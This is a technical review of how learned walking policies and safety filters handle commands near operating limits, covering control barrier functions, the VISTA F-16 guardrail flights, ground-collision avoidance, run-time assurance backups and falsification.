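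The reward for tracking a speed is usually exp(−e²/σ), where e is the difference between the commanded and actual speeds and σ sets the tolerance. *PACE* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) in effect uses σ = 0.25, so a robot that matches the command earns 1 per step, one that is off by 0.5 m/s earns 0.37, and one that is off by 1 m/s earns less than 0.02. Other terms penalise tilting, slipping feet, high torque and abrupt changes. A fall normally ends the episode. The reward has no separate term for recovery, so the policy learns to catch itself only because it earns nothing more after a fall.

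### An operating limit that nobody wrote down

A policy trained on speeds up to 1 metre per second will still output joint targets for a command of 2 metres per second, but those targets may not keep the robot standing. The training range becomes an operating limit, even though it may not be written into the software. An engineer can sensibly clip commands at the edge of the range, but this limits each of the command's three numbers separately.

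A command can lie within all three ranges and still be impossible. A robot that walks at speed v while turning at rate ω accelerates sideways at vω, and friction has to supply the force for this. At the limits that Wu and colleagues set for flat ground, 2 metres per second and 2 radians per second, the acceleration is 4 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.41. The tiled stairs in their hardware tests had a coefficient of 0.38, so the robot could not follow this command on a level floor with those tiles. Belli, Modugno and colleagues (2026) train a humanoid on commands of up to 3 metres per second and 3 radians per second in *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation*. Reaching both limits at once would require a coefficient of 0.92, more than many floors provide.

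On a drone, the designer of the mixer chooses which part of an impossible command goes unmet. In a walking policy, that priority results from training. Maslennikov and colleagues give forward and sideways speed twice the weight of turning. This probably makes the policy favour speed over turning on a slippery floor, but nobody can read the actual priority from the weights.

A robot may also be unable to follow an ordinary command because of its present state. In the simplest model of walking, a robot with its centre of mass at height h topples like Stein's broomstick, at a rate of √(g/h). To come to rest from speed v in one step, it has to put its foot at the capture point, which is v/√(g/h) ahead of its centre of mass. For a centre of mass 0.7 metres high, that is 27 centimetres ahead at 1 metre per second and 53 centimetres at 2. If the leg cannot reach that far in time, or there is no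 floor there, no policy can stop the robot in one step, even though a commanded speed of zero is in the middle of every training range.

A policy gets little practice at the edges of the command range even when training includes them. If the three numbers in a command are each drawn uniformly from their ranges, all three fall within 5% of their limits about once in 8,000 draws. A person who pushes a joystick all the way into a corner sends such a command. Wu and colleagues noticed that their robot often received boundary values in use but rarely in training, so they made 20% of the training commands combinations of the maximum speeds and another 10% commands to stand still. Commands with no forward or sideways speed had a 20% chance of including the maximum turn rate.

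Policies trained from the outset on the full range of ±1 metre per second often made the robot leap about or move its legs very rapidly, so the researchers began with ±0.5 metres per second and widened the forward range to ±1 and later ±2. On stairs and obstacles they kept the limit at ±1, because the simulated robot could not track faster commands there and the failures destabilised the training. The speed limit in training was therefore half as high on stairs as on flat ground, but the operator uses the same joystick on both.

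Deliberately sampling extreme commands plausibly helped, but Wu and colleagues did not measure its benefit separately in any of their comparisons. They credit a group of training changes, including this one, with an 11% higher peak score in their simulated test suite. In their appendix, they attribute an 11% higher peak reward to another change in the group, a rule that makes the commands add up to enough distance to cross the terrain.

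When a policy learns from recordings of people, the recordings determine which commands it practises. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HuMBLE*, use about three hours of human motion to train walking policies for three humanoids, including two Atlas robots from Boston Dynamics. They warn that steering commands that are absent or rare in the recordings can cause out-of-distribution failures. These commands can include transitions between speeds and combinations of speed and direction. Once the policy has learned to walk from the recordings, they train it further on arbitrary commands, while still rewarding it in a second task for matching the human motion.

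### Noisy commands and commands beyond the range

Maslennikov and colleagues tested TopA's policy under erratic commands. They added random noise to the intended command, which was to walk forward at 0.5 metres per second. At the strongest setting, the noise amounted to 0.7 metres per second and 2 radians per second, enough to reverse the direction of travel. They compared a policy with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, in which a second neural network learns to disturb the first. Other researchers had already used such an adversary to make the controllers of four-legged robots fail. The adversary for TopA could change the commanded speeds, falsify the gravity reading and push on the feet. The walking policy first trained alone for 1,000 iterations. The two networks then alternated, training for 200 iterations each, and repeated this cycle five times.

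The two policies were about equally reliable under the mildest noise, succeeding in 100 and 98 of 100 runs. When the turning noise reached 1.5 radians per second, the ordinary policy succeeded in 34 runs and the adversarially trained one in 85. At the strongest setting, the counts were 12 and 73. With 100 runs each, sampling error alone could not plausibly explain a difference that large.

The cause of the difference is less certain. The adversary also pushed the robot and falsified its gravity readings, so practice against these disturbances may account for part of the gain. Adversarial training also added 1,000 iterations, and Maslennikov and colleagues do not mention equal training time among the conditions they matched. Oddly, the ordinary policy fell in a separate simulated test while following a plain command of 0.5 metres per second, yet it completed every run with mild noise around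 the same command. The noise tests were apparently also simulated. On the real robot, both policies completed a course of about 100 metres, the adversarially trained one in 3.1 minutes and the other in about 6.

A policy could also survive noisy commands by responding weakly to all commands. The adversarially trained policy tracked steady commands more accurately in five of six directions, so it had not stopped following them. But accuracy on steady commands does not measure how quickly the policy responds to a change. A slow response would reduce the effect of noise, but it would also delay the robot when an operator suddenly has to reverse it.

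Han and colleagues trained policies for a four-legged robot on speeds up to 1 metre per second and then, in simulation, commanded 2 metres per second straight ahead. Their baseline policy fell repeatedly at first. The policy with their method, PACE, kept walking, with a median forward error of 0.11 metres per second over the 12-second test. Both policies used the same motors, so the robot was physically able to carry out the command. The baseline's falls are therefore fairly good evidence of a failed translation, though whoever commands twice the trained speed without testing it first is also partly responsible.

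PACE adds a disturbance observer, which compares the measured joint motion with a simple model of the robot and attributes the mismatch to an unknown torque τ_d. PACE subtracts the estimated τ_d from the PD controller's torque command and also passes the estimate to the policy. For a constant disturbance, the estimation error shrinks as e^(−Lt). Han and colleagues set L to 1 per second, so 37% of the error remains after one second. When a 0.48-second push ends, the estimate has reached only about 38% of its full value, yet PACE cut the recovery time after such a push by 65% compared with the baseline. Either the estimate gave the policy useful information even while incomplete, or the policy had learned better reactions by training with the observer.

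The observer may reintroduce integrator windup if it receives the requested torque instead of the torque that the motor delivers. When the motor saturates, the observer treats the missing torque as a disturbance and requests more to compensate. The estimate then changes at the rate L(τ_max + τ_d − τ_PD), where τ_PD is the PD controller's request. As long as that request stays above what the motor can deliver, the estimate keeps moving in the same direction. Using the measured torque, or freezing the estimate during saturation, would avoid this. The test at 2 metres per second covers only one command, without turning or sideways motion, so it does not settle whether the problem matters in practice.

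When Wu and colleagues lifted the speed limits in tests on their real robot, it crossed wooden stairs at an average of 1.31 metres per second, although training on stairs had stopped at 1.0. The steps were 10 centimetres high going up and 15 centimetres going down, while training had included steps of more than 25 centimetres, as well as speeds of 2 metres per second on flat ground. Training had therefore covered both the speed and the stairs, but never together, which makes this a milder test than commanding a speed the policy had never received on any terrain.

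### Staying upright by disregarding the command

A policy can also respond to a dangerous command by not carrying it out. In *Loco-Loco-RL*, Dowdy, Reizian and Chagas Vaz (2026) gave a small humanoid a cheap distance sensor that measures the ground ahead at 64 points. On rough terrain, the real robot often slowed down, stepped away or avoided places where it was likely to fall. Near ledges and large changes in height, it sometimes disregarded the commanded speed altogether. They consider this behaviour conservative because it protects the hardware but limits where the robot can go. They don't report how often the robot disregarded commands or how often doing so prevented a fall.

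Such behaviour is unsurprising given how these policies are trained. Many training set-ups, including the one for TopA, count each step's reward 1% less than the previous step's. Total future reward is then at most 100 times the reward of one step, or two seconds' worth at 50 steps a second. Suppose a robot can either follow a command of 1 metre per second past a ledge or stand still for half a second until the ledge no longer matters. By standing still, it loses almost all the tracking reward for 25 steps, about 22% of its future total. If only the tracking reward counts and the fall would come at once, pausing earns more reward on average whenever following the command carries more than a 22% risk of falling. If the ledge never went away, standing still indefinitely would earn more only if a fall were about 98% certain. In practice, rewards for good posture would lower both thresholds.

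Designers can shift this balance, sometimes without meaning to. Wu and colleagues loosened the tracking tolerance on difficult terrain because their robot could not follow fast commands there. For a command of 1 metre per second on the hardest obstacles, their rule doubles the tolerance, σ, from 0.25 to 0.5. Under the usual reward formula, a robot moving half a metre per second too slowly then receives 0.61 instead of 0.37. The change made training more stable, but it also reduced the reward the robot loses by ignoring commands where it is most likely to fall.

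Whether the robot should have disregarded a command depends on what the command would have done. If it would have taken the robot over a ledge, the command was bad, and the policy protected the robot much as an angle-of-attack limiter protects an aeroplane. Obeying would have been faithful execution of a bad command. If the ledge was a shadow or a step that the robot could have managed, disregarding the command was a failed translation. It is also a failed translation if the robot disregards a command to step back from a ledge because its forward-facing sensor still registers the drop. A false reading can make this kind of protection work against the operator, as happened with MCAS.

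A humanoid can also keep its balance and still be unsafe, for example if it stays upright in the path of a vehicle after an operator orders it to move. The policy's inputs describe only the robot's body and the ground, so the policy cannot weigh a possible fall against a collision. An emergency stop that cuts the motors would bypass the policy, but a standing humanoid would then collapse in the vehicle's path.

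A policy that cannot carry out a command can look the same as one that rejects it as unsafe. Belli and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid whose lower network could combine between one and eight layers of learned motion codes. With only one layer in use, the robot stood still when commanded to move at 3 metres per second. It fell in just 0.2% of runs, so the policy would seem excellent if judged only by falls. With three layers, the same robot reached 2.88 metres per second and never fell, which shows that the command was not dangerous and that the one-layer policy was unable to run.

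The policy with two layers walked at 0.40 metres per second under a command of 1.5, but at only 0.07 under a command of 3. The usual shape of the reward could explain this. Under a command of 3, a robot that can barely walk receives almost no reward whether it walks or stands, so the reward does not offset the risk of moving. An operator who pushed the joystick further to speed up a slow robot would then succeed at low commands but bring the robot almost to a halt at high ones.

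A command that the robot does not follow can cause problems later in a higher-level controller. A planner that sums the remaining distance over time would keep increasing that sum while the robot stays still, and could send a large command when the obstacle disappears. As with a saturated aileron, the remedy is to give the planner the speed that the robot actually achieved. It would also help if the walking policy could signal that it is not fully following the command, but the standard training gives it no output for that.

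### Getting up again

Standard training ends an episode when the robot falls, so the policy never practises from the ground. Even if the robot has enough torque to stand up, the policy may have no useful response in that state. Belli and colleagues instead treated a fall as part of the task. They started about 30% of the training episodes with the robot already on the ground, and later in training they also knocked it over while it was walking or running.

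In 1,024 simulated trials of 30 seconds each, the speed of the robot's body was changed abruptly every five seconds, by 5 metres per second forwards or backwards or by 3 metres per second sideways. The robot recovered from about 98% of the resulting falls, took 1.5 seconds on average to get upright, and went back to following its speed command.

This is strong evidence that a learned command layer can recover from states that most training leaves out, but all of it comes from simulation. On the real humanoid, Belli and colleagues tested only a policy for ordinary speed commands, under which the robot kept its balance but visibly oscillated. A simulated robot can hit the floor thousands of times without damaging its joints or sensors. If damaged states do not count as safe, a real robot may have left the recoverable set as soon as it hit the ground, even if it can still stand up. The 98% covers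 only falls, so it does not measure how often the policy kept a pushed robot from falling.

In hardware tests, Wu and colleagues jerked a four-legged robot sideways with a force of 80 to 100 newtons. With their controller, the robot stayed up in 18 of 20 trials. It stayed up in 5 of 20 with the manufacturer's learned controller, and in 7 to 11 of 20 with three other learned policies.

The operator in the fall-recovery experiment could send only speed commands, which cannot express "get up". The policy could get up on its own because the layer below the command could already produce that motion. The researchers had first trained a network to imitate 27 recordings of human motion, six of which showed a person falling and standing up.

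### Finding out which learned level failed

Belli and colleagues controlled a humanoid with learned policies at two levels. The upper level receives the speed command and selects motion codes, and the lower level turns those codes and the body's measurements into joint targets. The researchers froze the lower level before training the upper one so that they could examine each level's contribution separately.

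When the researchers removed the codes, the robot kept its balance and moved around, standing, walking and sometimes running briefly. When they kept the codes but removed the part of the lower network that summarises the body's state, it fell within a few steps in almost every run. Balance therefore depended mainly on the lower network, and the codes adjusted what that network did. But as the researchers point out, removing part of a network also gives the rest an input it has never received before, so the unfamiliar input may have caused some of the falls.

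A second comparison used two versions of the lower level, trained with different methods for learning the codes, and gave each an upper policy trained with the same reward, commands and settings. Both versions imitated the original motions about equally well, and both robots tracked speed about equally well, yet one fell in 2.1% of trials and the other in 10.2%. An engineer who checked only imitation and tracking errors would not have foreseen this difference. The lower level is the likely source of the extra falls, although one trained pair for each method is a small sample.

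It is harder to tell which layer failed when the planner also has to interpret a scene. Zhang and colleagues ran their walking policy under one controller for autonomous navigation and another for moving over boxes. If a robot had fallen in one of these demonstrations, the fall alone would not have shown whether the upper controller commanded an impossible speed or the walking policy mishandled a possible one. The same ambiguity arises when a vision-language-action model sends the commands, and the model may also have misinterpreted the instruction.

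A success rate for the whole task mixes these errors. To separate them, an experimenter needs to record whether the command suited the scene, how closely the robot followed it, and whether the robot kept its balance. Tracking and balance need separate measurements because a robot that stops when commanded to walk into a wall follows the command poorly but stays upright. Replaying the recorded commands through a second walking policy from the same simulated state would also help separate the errors, as the paired pushes did for the landing robot, although two policies with similar training may share a weakness.

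### Whether a better command would have helped

If a walking policy can't be retrained, an engineer might add a learned adapter that adjusts commands before they reach the policy. Li worked out how to check in advance whether such an adapter is worthwhile, using simulated walking robots with publicly available policies. The outcome measure was mechanical work, the energy that the joints put into the motion. A command was acceptable only if the robot stayed upright and reached the target.

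Li first measured how a four-legged robot responds to commands, overriding its normal commands with others from across the permitted range and collecting about 25,000 short stretches of walking. A model learned to predict from the robot's observation and a candidate command how far the robot would move and turn, how much effort it would use and how low its body would sink. The model explained about 94% of the variation in distance, 75% in effort and 88% in the lowest body height.

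The training data deliberately included stumbles and slips. A model trained only on good walking predicted sideways movement worse than a constant guess, because its training data contained too few examples of walking going badly. When the model was trained to predict absolute height instead of height above the ground, it explained only 25% of the variation, because hills and hollows masked the sinking of the body.

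Next, Li restarted the simulator from identical states and scaled the command by different factors. Picking the best command for each state after seeing every outcome would reduce the work by 5.2%, given that the choice had to preserve success and take at most 10% longer. No real adapter can reach this improvement, because it has to choose before the outcome is known.

In Li's experiment, a learned selector that chose commands from predictions recovered only 0.55% relative to a random mixture that used each command as often as the selector did. This comparison isolates the benefit of matching the command to the state, because slower walking generally takes less work, and a selector that often slows the robot down saves work even if it ignores the state. The gain was small because the error in the predicted differences between commands was 11.6%, more than twice the available improvement,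 so the selector often could not identify the better command. Good average predictions of effort helped little because they came largely from distinguishing hard situations from easy ones, while the selector had to distinguish between commands within one situation.

A larger audit also allowed changes to heading and turn rate. The criteria were a gain of at least 1% over both the random mixture and the best single adjustment, with at most 5% of choices breaking the conditions. The results counted against an adapter for ordinary commands to the four-legged robot and to a humanoid. They were inconclusive for two sets of states that arose under more elaborate controllers.

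These results don't measure recovery. In the main benchmark, about a fifth of the four-legged robot's attempts missed the success criteria, but no episode ended early, as one would after a fall. Near a fall, the choice of command might make far more than a 5% difference, and it could be easier to predict whether a command leads to a fall than to predict a small difference in work. But near-falls are rare in ordinary walking, so a model would have few examples to learn from.

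Li also built an adapter that searched for commands needing less effort and rejected those predicted to lower the body too far. With the posture limits chosen for four-legged robots, the humanoid ended a two-metre walk only 0.47 metres high, compared with an average of 0.94 metres with unaltered commands. This happened even though every command the adapter sent was within the permitted range of speeds. Stricter posture limits brought the average final height back to 0.93 metres.

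## Tests of safety filters and limiters placed in the command path

Like Li's adapter, a safety filter checks commands against a condition, but usually with a mathematical argument behind it. The filter passes harmless commands and changes the others as little as possible. Engineers like to put such filters around learned policies because the argument doesn't depend on how the policy works. The argument still relies on what the actuators can deliver, which is least certain near an operating limit.

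### The smallest change that keeps a condition true

An engineer first chooses a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is positive inside the permitted region, zero at its edge and negative outside. Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025), in *Braking within Barriers*, give the standard condition for keeping h from falling below zero:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes, which depends on the state and the actuator signal u. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often just a constant times h. Deep inside the region h is large, so the machine may approach the edge quickly. At the edge the right side is zero, and h may not fall any further. If the actuators can satisfy this condition everywhere in the region, h is called a control barrier function. At every step, the filter then solves a small optimisation problem:

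minimise ‖u − u_d‖² over the permitted u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where u_d is the signal that the pilot or policy requested.

For a car travelling at speed v, d metres from an obstacle, with brakes that can slow it by up to 8 m/s², a suitable function is h = d − v²/16, the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. At 10 m/s and 10 metres from the obstacle, h is 3.75 metres. With α(h) = h, the condition requires braking of at least 5 m/s². The filter raises the driver's braking to 5 m/s² if it is lower and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Whenever h is not negative, full braking satisfies the condition, so the filter has a solution.

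### When no permitted signal satisfies the condition

Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes can deliver only 4 m/s². The car needs 12.5 metres to stop and has 10, so it is outside the recoverable set. The filter still requires 5 m/s², so no permitted signal satisfies its condition and the optimisation problem is infeasible.

The problem can also be infeasible when the car could still stop. An engineer might simply use the distance to the obstacle, h = d. Braking changes the speed first and the distance only later, so the condition has to include the second derivative of h. In a common form, it requires braking of at least

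2κv − κ²d,

where a larger κ makes the filter intervene later. Suppose an obstacle appears 11 metres ahead of the car on a dry road, at the same speed of 10 metres per second. With κ = 1, the filter requires 9 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver, although full braking would stop the car in 6.25 metres. Raising κ to 4 makes the problem feasible again, but the filter then requires no braking until the car is 5 metres from the obstacle, which is too late. With κ = 2, the car would have stopped in time.

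*On the Degree of Safety* (2026) tests a similar repair on a simulated braking problem. When the optimisation first became infeasible, the controller raised κ from 4 to 8, which restored a solution only temporarily. The paper distinguishes such failures, which come from a poorly chosen condition, from states that remain infeasible even under maximum braking. *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control* (2026) defines a "barrier authority" for locating problem states in advance, which indicates whether the strongest permitted effort can still increase h. For an inverted pendulum, even that effort cannot increase h in two separate regions of the state space.

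Engineers often relax the condition so that the filter always has a solution. They replace the right side with −α(h) − δ, where δ is a slack variable, and add a penalty pδ² to the quantity being minimised. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that this solution is no longer guaranteed to be safe. On the wet road, an unsafe solution is still much better than none. With a large p, the filter applies all the available braking, and the car hits the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second instead of 10.

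A small penalty p lets the filter violate the original condition even when the brakes could have satisfied it. On the dry road, with the first choice of h and a driver who is not braking, p = 1 gives initial braking of about 3.0 m/s² instead of the required 5, while p = 100 gives 4.97. The relaxed filter therefore needs a high penalty, and an engineer should probably log every use of the slack, because the guarantee does not hold at those moments.

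Gacsi and colleagues avoid relaxation by building the filter around a backup controller that respects the actuator limits. Their problem is a car braking with its left and right wheels on different surfaces, such as ice and dry road. Full braking on both sides turns the car, while equal braking lengthens the stop. The filter simulates the backup controller over the next T seconds. It treats a state as safe if the backup would keep the car within the limits throughout and bring it to a small set of states where it can remain forever. The filter accepts any signal that preserves this option, so it can always use the backup's own signal.

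The resulting safe region can be smaller than the recoverable set. If the backup for the car on the dry road is full braking and T is one second, the filter excludes a speed of 10 metres per second at any distance, because stopping takes 1.25 seconds. A longer prediction enlarges the region but takes more computation. Gacsi and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. The method also requires an operating point at which the controls are not saturated, which in their problem means that the driver must not change the steering angle quickly.

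### Guardrails on the VISTA F-16

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the backup method on VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing control software. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. In five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024, a human pilot completed 14 test points and tried to break the limits. An AI pilot can also fly VISTA, but these tests did not use it.

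The filter sat above the aircraft's command layer and changed two commands, the roll rate and the load factor, which is the load on the aircraft in multiples of gravity. VISTA's existing software converted the load factor into a pitch rate and then into movements of the control surfaces. The backup was a level turn through 180 degrees. The filter kept simulating that turn from the current state, and took as h the smallest safety margin along the simulated path. It then mixed the two commands:

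u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh) for positive h.

The constant β sets how close to a limit the backup begins to dominate. At the edge of the safe region, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. Mixing avoids the computationally demanding derivatives that an optimising filter would need for an aircraft model with many variables. However, the formula can change a command more than necessary, because it can pull even a harmless command towards the backup turn.

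For the altitude test, the team set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot always kept some control. When he pushed against the floor, the aircraft bobbed gently as λ rose and fell. A sharper transition to the backup would have reduced this motion, but the team prioritized leaving the pilot some control. The filter also intervened rather far from the floor.

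A second limit was a geofence, an invisible vertical boundary. The pilot flew straight at it, and the filter banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the boundary. He then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the fence, but the aircraft kept its course. In a later test that combined the geofence with limits on altitude and load, the aircraft banked to 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle requires 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g, and the load limit was 4 g. At 76 degrees it would require 4.1 g, so the aircraft could not have banked slightly more steeply and stayed within both the altitude and load limits for long.

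The measured load factor did exceed its limits, by fractions of a g. The permitted range was 0.2 to 4 g, and the filter enforced it by clamping the command. In the filter's model, the load factor N follows the command u according to

dN/dt = (u − N)/τ,

where τ is a time constant. A quantity that obeys this equation never overshoots, so clamping the command would also limit the load. The real aircraft responds in a more complicated way. If its response had a damping ratio of 0.7, for example, a sudden command from 1 to 4 g would produce a peak of about 4.14 g. Singletary and colleagues suggest either clamping the command slightly inside the limit or treating the measured load as part of the state, with a better model of the response.

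The claim of success on all 14 test points is fair for the altitude limits and the geofence, but the load limit held only approximately. A small overshoot above 4 g does not matter on a jet built for 9 g, but it could if 4 g were the most the wing could bear. If the 14 tests were a random sample of such encounters, seeing no failures would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 19%.

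The filter also did not control airspeed, and its model assumed an angle of attack of zero. During some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. At the same angle of attack, a wing needs twice the speed to produce 4 g as to produce 1 g, so a slow aircraft may be unable to deliver a load command that the filter allows. Singletary and colleagues propose additions to the filter, including limits on angle of attack and pitch.

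### Ground-collision avoidance under a second filter

Automatic ground-collision avoidance takes over when an aircraft is about to fly into terrain, rolls the wings level and pulls up. A warning would not help a pilot who has passed out under high acceleration. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites a total incapacitation of 28 seconds in such cases. The system entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft by 2019, according to figures the paper cites. These rescues are easier to count than most prevented accidents because the system acts only when a crash is seconds away.

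The system acts this late deliberately, because pilots dislike interventions they consider unnecessary. A well-designed system waits until the last moment and then pulls up as hard as it is allowed to. It also must not overstress the aircraft or the pilot, cause a loss of control, or prevent the pilot from intervening. Waiting leaves little spare height for the pull-up, which these requirements may also restrict.

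Altunkaya and Özkol simulated an F-16 with separate filters for avoiding the ground and staying within the flight envelope. The ground filter uses the same kind of condition as the car that measures only distance, but replaces d with the height above a 100-metre buffer and braking with pitch rate. They tuned its constants for different pitch angles, bank angles and speeds to make it act late and forcefully. Its output goes to the envelope filter, which changes it as little as possible to keep the angle of attack and load factor within their limits.

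In one run, the aircraft started at 1,000 metres with an unresponsive pilot. The ground filter did nothing for about four seconds, then commanded the maximum pitch rate. The envelope filter reduced that command because of the load limit, but the aircraft still cleared the buffer. The same thing happened in a run from 3,500 metres.

The two filters conflict when the ground filter needs a higher pitch rate than the envelope filter permits. A single optimisation containing both conditions would then have no solution, a problem that *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) describes in general form. Two filters in series always produce a command, but when they conflict, it meets only the last filter's condition.

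How much margin the aircraft needs follows from the height lost in the pull-up. At constant speed V and constant load factor n, an aircraft diving at angle γ loses

(V²/g) · ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

before it is level. The table applies this to a 45-degree dive at 250 metres per second. It assumes that the ground filter times the pull-up for 9 g and a lowest height of 100 metres.

| Load factor the envelope filter allows | Height lost in the pull-up | Lowest height |
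|---|---|---|
| 9 g | 229 m | 100 m |
| 7 g | 304 m | 25 m |
| 6 g | 363 m | hits the ground |

The buffer can absorb a small restriction, but then it no longer covers errors in the terrain map or the aircraft model. It is better for the ground filter to start the pull-up early enough for the load that the envelope filter will allow. Across 850 simulated dives from random starting states, the average lowest height was 100 metres, exactly the size of the buffer, which suggests that the tuning had already accounted for the restricted pull-up.

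When there is not enough height, the right priority depends on which envelope limit is active. Exceeding the stall angle doesn't help, because a stalled wing produces less lift. Exceeding the load limit may bend the aircraft but still save it. The China Airlines 747 survived more than twice its design load. Altunkaya and Özkol's filter converts the load limit into an angle of attack and enforces the lower of that angle and the stall angle, so it treats both limits the same way. A limiter that blocks the only useful control movement can also prevent recovery, which is why the F-16 has a manual pitch override.

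One of the 850 dives ended in a crash. In that dive, the aircraft started at 1,121 metres, flying at 330 metres per second with its nose 65 degrees down and its wings banked 97 degrees. If it was moving in the direction of its nose, a 9 g pull-up would take about 770 metres by the formula above. That left 350 metres, or 1.2 seconds of descent, to roll level and build up the load. The dive may well have been unrecoverable from the start, so the crash is weak evidence against the filters. The 849 successful dives were over flat ground and used a nominal aircraft model, and Altunkaya and Özkol acknowledge that performance could degrade if the model were badly wrong.

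They also simulated a pilot who kept pushing the nose down. The aircraft stayed clear of the buffer, but the ground filter's pitch commands switched rapidly on and off. VISTA's bobbing at the altitude floor was a milder case of the same interaction, in which the filter returns control and the pilot or controller immediately repeats the dangerous command. A learned policy trained without the filter could keep repeating it indefinitely.

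### Whether a trusted backup is enough

Run-time assurance monitors a controller and switches to a trusted backup when needed. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), it requires both a backup and a switching condition; an alarm is not enough. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the Simplex backup doesn't have to match the main controller's abilities. It only has to keep the machine safe, so it can be simple enough to verify.

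With a trustworthy backup, the learned policy above it can be as opaque and aggressive as its designers like, provided the backup takes over while the machine is still in a state from which that backup can recover. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) therefore separates the safe set, where no limit is broken, from the recoverable set inside it, and places the trigger inside the recoverable set. According to the paper, treating the two sets as the same is a common error in applied run-time assurance.

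Suppose that the toppling machine, dx/dt = x + u, is damaged once |x| reaches 1.2, and that the backup can use |u| up to 1. The backup can recover only when |x| is below 1, so a monitor that waits for 1.2 is always too late. Even a trigger at 1 is too late if the monitor checks only at intervals. If the policy can push outwards with 0.8 until the next check, the backup must take over by |x| = 0.83 when checks are 0.1 seconds apart, and by 0.29 when they are 0.5 seconds apart. The longer interval keeps the policy out of most of the recoverable set.

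*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* also requires the backup to have more authority than the policy, on the grounds that it could not otherwise undo the policy's actions. This is too strict for the toppling machine, which a backup with equal authority can bring back from any |x| below 1 if the backup starts in time. On most vehicles, the policy and the backup share motors or control surfaces, so giving the backup more authority means withholding some from the policy, which may need it.

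Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, tested a switch of this kind on a simulated drone that moves only in a vertical plane. A learned policy chose the thrust, the turning moment and how long to hold them (0.04 to 0.32 seconds). Before each action, a monitor predicted the drone's tilt at the end of the hold. If the prediction exceeded 9.57 degrees, a conventional backup controller took over and updated its output every 0.04 seconds.

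The threshold comes from the backup's formula, which adds together terms for tilt, rotation, position and velocity. The tilt term is proportional to the tilt and reaches the maximum moment on its own at about 11.96 degrees. Haroon and colleagues set the takeover at 80% of that angle, but this margin does not cover the other terms. A drone that is tilted 9 degrees and still rotating outwards needs more moment than its tilt alone would require, so the backup may already be saturated when it takes over.

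The drone can still recover at saturation, because its maximum moment gives an angular acceleration of 20 radians per second squared, enough to bring it upright from rest at 12 degrees in about 0.2 seconds. The calculated 11.96 degrees is therefore a limit of the proof. Beyond that angle, the backup is no longer guaranteed to reduce the error, although it probably still would in many cases.

With the switch in place, the planar drone's tilt never exceeded the threshold in the reported tests. Haroon and colleagues also trained a policy with a penalty for predicted violations but no override, and its best version exceeded the threshold in about 35% of time steps. Their claim that the override excludes violations by construction seems too strong, because they note in their appendix that the tilt can grow for a while even as the backup reduces the overall error. Still, the tests are good evidence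 that an override holds a limit better than a penalty does.

For a drone that moves in three dimensions, the backup failed its own stability check. When it updated its output every 0.04 seconds, some errors in the linear model grew by 19% with each update. An update interval below about 0.037 seconds would have made it stable in that model. The learned policy flew well and never triggered the switch to the backup, even with the drone's mass changed by 30%, so the tests gave very little evidence about whether the backup would have rescued it.

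Berrueta and colleagues' safety argument covers the timing of the switch to a recovery controller. Their monitor schedules the switch before the machine leaves the tube of states from which that controller provably works. On a full-size racing car in the rain, the recovery controller repeatedly brought the car back from an aggressive line at the limit of its grip. In simulated drone flights past uncertain obstacles, the method outperformed barrier-function filters with and without a backup controller.

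They argue that barrier-function filters need an accurate model at the edge of the operating range, where models are least accurate, and reduce performance by steering the machine away from that edge. Their own guarantee needs an accurate model only of the recovery controller. This is an advantage for opaque policies, but timing the handover still involves predicting where the policy will take the machine. If the policy turns sharply and unexpectedly, the machine could leave the tube before the recovery controller takes over.

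Several backup controllers can cover more states than one. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), each backup has its own certified region, and the main controller may continue as long as at least one backup certifies its next action. When the system must switch, it gives priority to the backup that recovers fastest, and it can change to another during the recovery. An aircraft, for example, could have one backup for deep stalls and another for ordinary levelling.

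Humanoids are harder to protect because they have no obvious equivalent of a level turn. *Towards Safe World Models* treats stopping safely as a separate recovery task that requires more than suppressing the current action. *Not an Accident* (2026) found that sequences of individually legitimate goals can bring a humanoid into states its safety filters cannot handle.

The best available backup for a falling humanoid may be a neural network, such as Belli and colleagues' policy, which recovered from about 98% of simulated falls. But a success rate over random falls doesn't identify the states from which the policy fails. An engineer needs at least an approximate boundary around those states to decide where the monitor should trigger the backup.

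## Searching for failures before use and detecting them during operation

To draw such a boundary, an engineer has to find the states and commands from which recovery fails. Ordinary use reveals them slowly, because a well-tuned machine seldom gets near them. Falsification speeds this up by searching automatically, usually in simulation, for inputs that make the machine violate a stated requirement. No search finds every failure, so a machine in use also needs signals that show when its command layer is losing control.

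### Turning a requirement into a margin

Falsification searches for failures using a margin, a number that is positive if a flight meets the requirement and negative if the flight violates it. For ground avoidance, the margin can be the flight's lowest height above the ground. A pass/fail result would give the search little guidance, because a flight that clears the ground by 5 metres passes just like one that clears it by 500.

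Engineers write more complicated requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how signals change over time. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, apply it to traffic rules for ships. If ρ(A) is the margin of a statement A, then

ρ(not A) = −ρ(A) and ρ(A or B) = max(ρ(A), ρ(B)).

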